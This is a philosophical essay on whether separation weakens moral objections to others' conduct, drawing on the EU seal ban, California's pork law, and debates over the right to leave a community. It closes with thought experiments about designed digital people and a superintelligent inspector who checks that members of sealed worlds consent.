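The hunters who killed seals off Canada lived under a different government from the Europeans who objected. In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of most seal products, including imports. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other Indigenous communities, products from small hunts that helped to manage marine resources, and items travellers bought for themselves. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members may not discriminate against one another's goods, but they may restrict trade when necessary to protect "public morals".

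Some of the evidence for the ban was about people's feelings. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, noted that the European Commission had received a massive number of letters and petitions. The Commission described citizens' "deep indignation and repulsion" at the trade in skins from seals that might have died in avoidable pain. Few of these people can have seen a hunt in person, but campaigners had been showing Europeans photographs and films of the killing for decades, so their distress didn't come from bare knowledge alone.

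The Appellate Body accepted that Europeans had two moral concerns, rather than treating the ban as relief for unpleasant feelings. They objected to the inhumane killing of seals and to their own part in it, as consumers whose purchases helped to keep the trade going. The second concern, complicity, differs from the five complaints that people might make about the closed house, because a shopper who feels complicit minds helping to pay for the killing as well as the killing itself.

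A trade ban can completely end Europeans' complicity in the hunts, because those who buy no seal products no longer pay for them. It does much less for the seals, which suffer just as much if hunters sell their skins on another continent. The ban helps seals only if hunters kill fewer of them or kill them more humanely. The Commission had hoped to encourage more humane killing, and its original proposal would have admitted products from hunts that avoided needless pain, to give other countries a reason to improve their methods.

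The WTO panel that first heard the seal case asked whether the concern about seals belonged to the EU's standards of right and wrong, and found enough evidence in European animal welfare laws that it did. None of the WTO's judges had to decide whether Europeans were right. A rule of this kind allows a purely moral objection, without proof of harm to the people who object. If the members of the closed house made candles for export, a country with a settled moral tradition against eating the dead might be able to ban the candles. It would have to show that the ban was necessary and that it treated other exporters consistently, and the rule would give it no power to stop the meal.

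The dispute also raised the question of whether a country may protect its own morals by acting against what people do abroad. The Appellate Body recognised that the question was important but left it open. Neither side had argued the point, and everyone agreed that the EU had a sufficient connection with the hunts.

The EU lost the case, although the ban itself was found necessary to protect public morals. According to the WTO's summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the EU had not justified how it applied the ban, particularly the Inuit exception. Products from Greenland had easier access to the European market than products from Canada and Norway. The EU had argued that people should not make animals suffer without a sufficient reason, and that the survival of Inuit communities and their culture was such a reason. The panel found no evidence that the European public ranked that survival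 above the welfare of seals, since the public's concern seemed to be about seal hunts in general.

The EU kept the ban but changed its exceptions. *EU evaluation of import ban on seal products threatens protection*, in The Brussels Times, explains that in 2015 the EU removed the exception for managing marine resources and kept those for Indigenous hunts and travellers. In May 2024 the Commission began a formal review of the rules. The campaign group Humane World for Animals complained in *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025) that the Commission had published only a summary of the public consultation. In October 2026 Seals, Stigma and Survival, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, still described the final report as delayed.

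Some of the ban's opponents now live inside the EU. Henriksson (2025), in *Ban on the trade in seal products*, told the Commission that seal numbers in the Baltic had risen sharply and that the animals were damaging fishing gear and fish stocks. She argued that the ban removed the incentive for regulated hunting and hurt coastal communities in Finland and Sweden. Most Europeans who support the ban never encounter the seals that these fishers have to live with. Inuit hunters may legally sell their products, but according to the campaigners' letter, European consumers have little interest in seal products from anywhere.

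### Pork from other states

California's voters made a similar decision about pork in 2018, when about 63 per cent of them approved Proposition 12. It includes a ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Its supporters cited food safety as well as cruelty. California eats about 13 per cent of the country's pork and produces hardly any, so nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

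Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa, and that the US Constitution implicitly forbids this by giving Congress power over trade between the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected their challenge. All nine justices agreed that a state law isn't automatically invalid just because it changes how people behave elsewhere. They split five to four against letting the producers try to prove that the burden on trade outweighed the law's benefits.

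Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, doubted that judges could weigh the farmers' costs against the moral benefits that voters saw in the law, and he would leave that choice to the voters. When nobody can do the weighing, the result depends on who gets to decide. Friedman used a similar difficulty to argue for leaving readers of pornography alone, but in California it helped the people who objected, because they had already won the vote.

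Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that this could lead one state to close its market to fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or to goods from companies that paid for their employees' abortions, while another state excluded companies that didn't. California is large enough for producers to change their methods to keep selling there. Several large states with opposite moral views could each put pressure on the whole country, and Americans would then have more reason to care how people voted in states they never visited.

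The ruling didn't end the dispute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear another challenge, from pork producers in Iowa. The industry also sought help from Congress, where a bill introduced that July would stop states from dictating how farmers elsewhere raise their livestock. Congress has the power to pass such a law, so each side has a reason to keep lobbying.

The EU and California acted within their own borders, which makes their laws easier for a liberal to accept than the prosecutions in Utah. People may normally refuse to buy something for any reason, but a ban also binds neighbours who don't share the objection. A Californian who wants cheaper bacon and sees nothing wrong with the crates can no longer buy it in the state because other Californians disapprove.

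### What kept the conflicts alive

| Place of the conduct | Kind of separation | Main complaints | Legal outcome | What kept the conflict alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | Closed doors | Moral decline, danger to the young, shock | Northern Ireland changed its law in 1982 | A shared criminal law |
| Utah | Desert, and weeks of travel until the railway | Immorality, despotism, wrongs to women | The church gave way in 1890 | Political union and alleged victims |
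| Seal hunts, many off Canada | An ocean and a national border | Cruelty and complicity | The EU amended its ban and kept it | Trade and alleged victims |
| Pig farms outside California | State borders | Cruelty, complicity, food safety | California's law survived | Trade, alleged victims and a shared Congress |

Distress was probably present in all four disputes, but no court relied on it alone. The Strasbourg judges held that it was not enough to justify punishment, and in the seal case the angry letters served as evidence of a moral standard. Distress may still have mattered, because lawyers have to make arguments that courts will accept, and politicians who are simply disgusted can usually object on other grounds, such as despotism or the protection of the young.

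A better test is whether each of the three distant conflicts would have ended without one of its causes. Political union mattered most in Utah. If the territory had been a foreign country, Congress couldn't have prosecuted Reynolds, seized the church's property or offered statehood as a reward. Americans might still have condemned polygamy there, but they would have had much less to argue about. Political union can't explain the seal dispute, because neither Canada nor Norway belongs to the EU.

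Ending all trade would have relieved Europeans and Californians of complicity, but it might not have satisfied those who cared mainly about the animals. Someone who objects to a seal's pain has the same reason to object when nobody in Europe buys the skin. The trade helped cause her complaint, but it also gave her the best means of putting pressure on the hunters, and she would lose that if it ended.

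In all three distant conflicts, the objectors believed that someone was suffering without having properly agreed to it. The seals and the pigs could not consent, and critics of polygamy thought that Mormon wives had not truly done so. Judge Walsh, who dissented in Dudgeon's case, argued that laws against animal cruelty enforce morality, because they condemn people for enjoying an animal's pain. Feinberg would have said that such laws protect the animal, as he did about the dogs on the ranch, but on either view, moving the animal farther away doesn't reduce its suffering.

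This plausibly explains why distance did so little in these cases, and it would also apply to a sealed world in which people wronged somebody. But it doesn't neatly separate these cases from the Belfast one, where opponents of reform also claimed to be protecting the young. The difference was that the court in the Belfast case could let the law go on protecting the young while leaving consenting adults alone. The closed house looks more like Dudgeon's home than like a pig farm. If its members moved away and neither traded with the town nor shared a government with it, the townswoman would have none of the grounds that kept the other conflicts going, unless she counted the corpse as a victim.

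Four cases can't establish any of this. All four reached a high court, whereas disputes that distance settled would have left no judgments to read. We can therefore learn from these cases why some conflicts persist despite distance, but almost nothing about how often distance ends them. The cases also come only from Europe and North America and differ in many ways. None involved complete separation, since news and money kept moving in both directions, and the Mormons became less isolated over time.

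Mill wrote that his countrymen hardly objected to polygamy among Muslims, Hindus and the Chinese, but seemed to hate it when people who spoke English and called themselves Christians practised it. If he was right, similarity mattered more than distance. The members of the closed house grew up in the town and speak its language, so the town might mind their custom on another star more than it minds the same custom among strangers on the next continent. After a few centuries apart, their descendants might be foreign enough for the town to stop caring.

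## When someone inside the separate community is wronged

The members of the closed house all agreed to be eaten, so it has been hard to say whom they wrong. If one of them had not really agreed, the townswoman could complain on that person's behalf, whether or not she herself lost any sleep. Such a complaint is more than mere offence, and the harm principle already covers it.

Distance doesn't weaken a victim's complaint. Feinberg would have stopped the man who tortured dogs in the middle of his ranch, and he would have had the same reason to do so on another planet. But distance can hide the wrong. In a town, a frightened member might confide in a nurse or a shopkeeper, whereas in a sealed world she would have no outsider to tell. Keeping outsiders ignorant looked like an easy way to spare them distress, but it would also prevent the people most likely to help her from learning that she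 needs help.

### A signature under pressure

Suppose Ruth, an elderly member, wants to be buried. Her daughter warns her that if she refuses to be eaten, nobody in the house will nurse her or speak to her again, so Ruth signs the consent form. She did not fully consent, so on Feinberg's account eating her would wrong her, even though she would be dead by then. Her daughter has already wronged her by making the threat.

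Some pressure leaves consent intact. If the daughter had said only that a burial would disappoint her, most people would think Ruth had still made her own choice. A threat of expulsion is harder to judge. Churches and clubs may normally expel people who reject their rules, and a thirty-year-old member with a job in town could ignore the threat, but Ruth is eighty and gave the house all her savings.

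Political theorists call people in her position internal minorities, meaning members whom a minority community may treat badly. Theorists disagree about whether outsiders should step in or only make sure such people can leave.

### The freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001) set out the choice by describing two imaginary societies. Both forbid aggression, which he defined as being the first to use or threaten violence against people or their property. In the Federation of Liberty, communities may not attack one another, but each runs its own affairs, even if its members have no freedom. In the Union of Liberty, a community may restrict only people who have agreed to the restrictions.

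Kukathas admitted that the Federation could contain slavery. Outsiders could shelter anyone who escaped and broadcast news about life elsewhere, but they couldn't force a community to let the broadcasts in. A captive might be able to appoint outsiders to free her, since they would be acting in her defence. But outsiders who only suspected that a community held captives would have no right to inspect its buildings or records, so they could help Ruth only if she managed to ask them.

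The Union could help her without being asked. But it would need a central court with final authority over what liberty requires, and Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to take control of it. The Union would also have to decide what to do about parents, who restrict their children's liberty every day without consent. He found neither society attractive, but leaned towards the Federation because he distrusted attempts to control abuses of power by creating a greater power.

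His later book, *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), develops this preference. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title pictures a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands, which people may found or move between. Kukathas grants the individual only one fundamental right, the right to leave, and holds that no authority may keep people in a community against their will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, he thinks a member has this freedom as long as nobody physically restrains her, however much she would lose by leaving. The daughter hasn't locked the door, so on this view Ruth is free to leave.

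### Why some people stay

In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998) argued that this view overlooks what happens inside families. Kukathas had proposed judging a way of life by whether the people in it were prepared to acquiesce. Okin replied that women may acquiesce because they lack power, or because they have learned almost from birth to think of themselves as inferior. She pointed out that Kukathas had warned, when arguing against special rights for groups, that a group's elite and its ordinary members may want different things. She thought this warning also applied when the elite was dealing with its own members.

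Forced marriage was one of Okin's examples. Kukathas thought that a court should annul such a marriage if the bride appealed to it, but that immigrant communities were otherwise entitled to try to live by their own ways. Okin took this to mean that parents may coerce their daughters if they can get away with it, and families have many ways to make an appeal very difficult. To appeal, Ruth would have to denounce her own daughter, who brings her meals.

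*Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) distinguishes three obstacles to leaving. A community may forbid what someone wants to do, it may punish her for doing it, for example by banishing her, or she might lose her sense of who she is if she leaves. Fagan illustrates the third obstacle with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage made her a mature woman. Their parents often would not take them back because of the disgrace, and Fagan asks what such a woman would be leaving for.

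Some people do overcome this obstacle and leave, as Fagan accepts, but his example makes it hard to believe that being allowed to leave is enough.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, Okin added that the terms of leaving also affect people who stay, an idea she took from the economist Albert Hirschman. Under the Orthodox law that governs Jewish divorce in Israel, a wife can't remarry unless her husband grants her a bill of divorce, and some husbands demand money for it. A husband who can leave more easily than his wife is likely to have more say in the marriage, even if neither of them ever leaves. Similarly, Ruth's daughter might hesitate to threaten her if they both knew that Ruth could move to a comfortable home the next day.

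But Ruth doesn't want to move. She wants to stay with her family and have a burial, and a right to leave makes her choose between them. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience, but argue in *Living According to Conscience* that his theory does not protect it adequately. Okin later suggested giving women a real say in their communities, which would suit Ruth better but would also mean that outsiders helped write the community's rules.

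Okin's argument risks treating a woman's acceptance of a custom only as proof of how well her community has trained her, so that nothing she says can count in the custom's favour. Congress treated the Mormon women who defended polygamy in much this way. Bhikhu Parekh, replying to Okin, pointed out that some adult women choose practices that would be unacceptable if adults imposed them on children. Outsiders therefore need evidence of coercion that doesn't depend on their dislike of the custom, such as threats, confiscated savings or lies about life elsewhere. Ruth's case includes a threat. Another woman of eighty who signed the same form cheerfully, with money in the bank and friends in town, would not be a victim just because the townswoman couldn't imagine signing it.

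### A child who has known nothing else

Ruth's granddaughter grew up in a sealed settlement founded by the same community. She has attended the meals since she was six, and her teachers told her that only heartless people bury their dead. At eighteen she gladly signs the form, and nobody has threatened her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist William Galston listed four conditions for a meaningful right to leave. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. The granddaughter may meet none of these conditions. Young children could not meet them in any community, so it makes little sense to rely on a child's freedom to leave to protect her.

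Feinberg thought children had a right to an "open future", so their education should give them the knowledge and skills to choose whatever kind of life suited them as adults. The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The parents had argued that further schooling conflicted with their religious way of life.

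Liberals tend to disagree about such cases because they value different things most. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts those who base liberalism on autonomy, and want the state to defend internal minorities, with those who base it on toleration, and see no wrong for the state to correct as long as people can leave. The political philosopher Brian Barry wanted the same laws for everybody and opposed most religious exemptions. Mitnick, in *Liberalism and Membership*, quotes his view that a society owes its members the opportunity to change their minds about religion, and that this "entails more than the absence of legal sanctions against apostasy". Barry was defending the freedom to criticise religion, but his point applies at least as well to a settlement that keeps out all criticism. Mitnick thinks Barry is too hostile to exemptions, but suggests that the court in *Yoder*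 gave too little thought to the children's interest in a secondary education.

But every upbringing makes some ways of life hard to choose. Children in the town learn that eating the dead is monstrous, and most of them would struggle to join the closed house later. Governments can also misuse the ideal of an open future. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have barred people under 18 from mosques and justified the ban partly as a way to keep young Uighurs' options open.

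The settlement seems to wrong the granddaughter by lying to her about everyone else and leaving her unable to live among them, but not by teaching her its rite. Honest teachers and a broader education would correct that wrong without stopping the meals. If the granddaughter had both and the townswoman still objected, the townswoman would be objecting to the meal itself.

### People made for the purpose

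In a third possible case, the owner of a private universe wants to practise the rite but has no companion who is willing to be eaten, so a superintelligence creates one. She is conscious, lives happily to eighty and dies of natural causes. She has always wanted her friends to eat her body, because the superintelligence gave her that wish.

Nobody threatened or lied to her. She would never have existed if the owner had not wanted the meal, so, as with the child in Parfit's example, it is hard to say that anyone harmed her. We may feel uneasy about designing a person's wishes, but there may be no victim here.

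Now suppose the AI designed her to want to die at thirty, in perfect health, because the owner prefers younger meat. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), an animal bred to want to be eaten recommends its own shoulder to the diners. The created woman would consent as sincerely as that animal does, but she would lose decades of life, and the person who benefits from her consent had it designed into her. Her consent is therefore poor evidence that nobody has wronged her. Ordinary parents also shape what their children want, but they can't install a particular wish, and their children often rebel.

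Yampolskiy would let owners play the villain in their personal universes, as long as they don't infringe on the preferences of other sentient beings. Both are possible because the other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Murdering a zombie would be something like killing a character in a video game. A moralist might still call it a free-floating evil, meaning an evil that wrongs no one.

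If the inhabitants were conscious, the owner would be a tyrant whose subjects could not leave and might not know there was anywhere else to go. The "undo button" that Yampolskiy offers owners would not help much. It could restore a tortured inhabitant to her state before the torture, but she would still have suffered. He also counts it as an advantage that if the AI running a universe failed, the damage would affect only that universe and its "virtual inhabitants", but this is reassuring only if they feel nothing.

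Owners could not tell by talking to the inhabitants whether they were conscious. Yampolskiy wants the simulations to be so good that users can't distinguish them from reality, so a zombie would scream and plead exactly as a person would. Some philosophers doubt that zombies are possible, because they think anything that works like a human mind in every relevant respect must be conscious. A designer could try to avoid the problem by using simple puppets controlled by the AI. But the puppets would have to be convincing without containing anything like the minds they imitated, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

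Carlsmith would forbid people to abuse a digital mind even in their own backyard, and he expects new tensions once people can create suffering on personal computers. To enforce such a ban, officials might have to inspect every computer, much as Feinberg feared they would have to look behind every locked door. The loss of privacy would be easier to justify if someone could torment thousands of digital people on a single machine.

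Carlsmith's view doesn't justify interfering with every strange society. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to slow-moving aliens with something like factory farms. Carlsmith agrees that preventing such suffering can justify crossing a boundary. But if the aliens were peaceful and spent everything they had on paperclips, he thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though he would find their civilisation pointless.

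People have begun to propose protections for digital minds without knowing whether such minds exist. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas recommend that organisations develop conscious AI only if this would help people prevent its mistreatment or understand its risks and benefits, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. An owner who wanted conscious subjects for his own amusement would fail the first condition. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a precaution that took few resources, in case the models had any welfare to protect. This right of exit was very limited, since the user could start a new conversation at once.

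### What an inspector could check

A superintelligence could do a lot for Ruth. It could speak to her alone, notice that she wanted a burial, and find out about her daughter's threat. It could ask every member to renew their consent each year and let them withdraw it at any time by saying so. It could do all this without reporting the details to anyone outside, so a world could be inspected without exposing its members to gossip. The townswoman would know only that an inspector had found no coercion, and she would have to trust the inspector.

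Galston's conditions show where such help would be most and least effective.

| Condition for leaving | What a superintelligence could provide | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An honest account of life elsewhere | The community may regard the account as an attack on its beliefs |
| Capacity to assess alternatives | Schooling and patient answers to questions | Young children still can't decide |
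| Psychological independence | Protection from threats and isolation | Telling indoctrination from sincere devotion |
| Fitness for another life | Money, a home, language lessons and work | Relatives and dependants who stay behind |

Dependants make leaving hard even for people who are otherwise free to go. A mother who wanted to leave the settlement could not simply abandon her small children, and if she took them with her, their father would lose them. An AI could arrange visits, but it couldn't let both parents raise the children full time in different worlds.

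Psychological independence is even harder to check. To learn whether the granddaughter really endorsed the rite, an inspector might want to know what she would choose after a year in the town. If she didn't want to go, it could try to predict her choice by simulating her in detail. But a sufficiently detailed simulation might be conscious. If so, the inspector would have created another young woman, sent her away from home, and perhaps deleted her at the end of the year.

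Kukathas would probably object to the inspector. It would resemble the central court in his Union of Liberty, but with far more power and a single interpretation of what counts as consent. An AI might resist the factions he expected to capture a human court, but whoever chose its interpretation would have decided many disputes in advance. His alternative looks worse in a sealed world than it did on Earth, though. He hoped that people would deal with disagreements through persuasion and that those who escaped would find shelter elsewhere. Neither can happen if no message or traveller can cross the boundary, and a victim inside depends entirely on whoever controls the seal. Sealed worlds would therefore need, at a minimum, an inspector that could hear a request to leave and act on it.

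### Whom the inspector should protect

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets the Babyeaters, aliens who have far more children than they can raise and eat their own conscious young. The adults don't deny that the children suffer, but they regard eating them as a moral duty, so inspection could not settle the dispute. The humans decide to intervene by force, though Carlsmith notes that they look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

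A third species, the Superhappies, then arrives. They are more powerful than the humans, have abolished their own pain, and are horrified that human parents let their children feel pain. They propose to change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before they became conscious, humans would stop suffering, and humans and Superhappies would both start eating unconscious young as a concession to the Babyeaters. In one of the story's two endings, the human crew destroys an inhabited star system to cut the Superhappies' route to the rest of humanity.

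The humans in the story don't accept separation as an excuse for the Babyeaters, yet they kill to secure their own separation. They could say that the cases differ because a scraped knee is not like being eaten alive and pain may help a child grow up. That is a good reply, but it is a moral argument. All three species could accept an inspector's report on which children were conscious and how much each suffered, and still disagree about which suffering was wrong.

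People can also disagree about who can be a victim. The townswoman might say that every meal in the closed house has a victim, because a corpse has a claim to respect that nobody can sign away, not even the person whose body it was. An inspector whose makers agreed with her would have to stop the meal in every world, while one whose makers didn't would stop only meals like Ruth's, even if both inspectors had the same information about every death and every signature.

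Protecting anything that could possibly be a victim is a sensible precaution for the inhabitants of private universes. An owner who can't torment an inhabitant that isn't conscious loses only a game, whereas a conscious inhabitant without protection could suffer for as long as the machine ran. The same precaution is harder to defend for corpses. It would deprive the members of a rite that may be central to their lives, and no discovery about what the dead can feel would persuade the townswoman that she was mistaken, because she never claimed that they felt anything.
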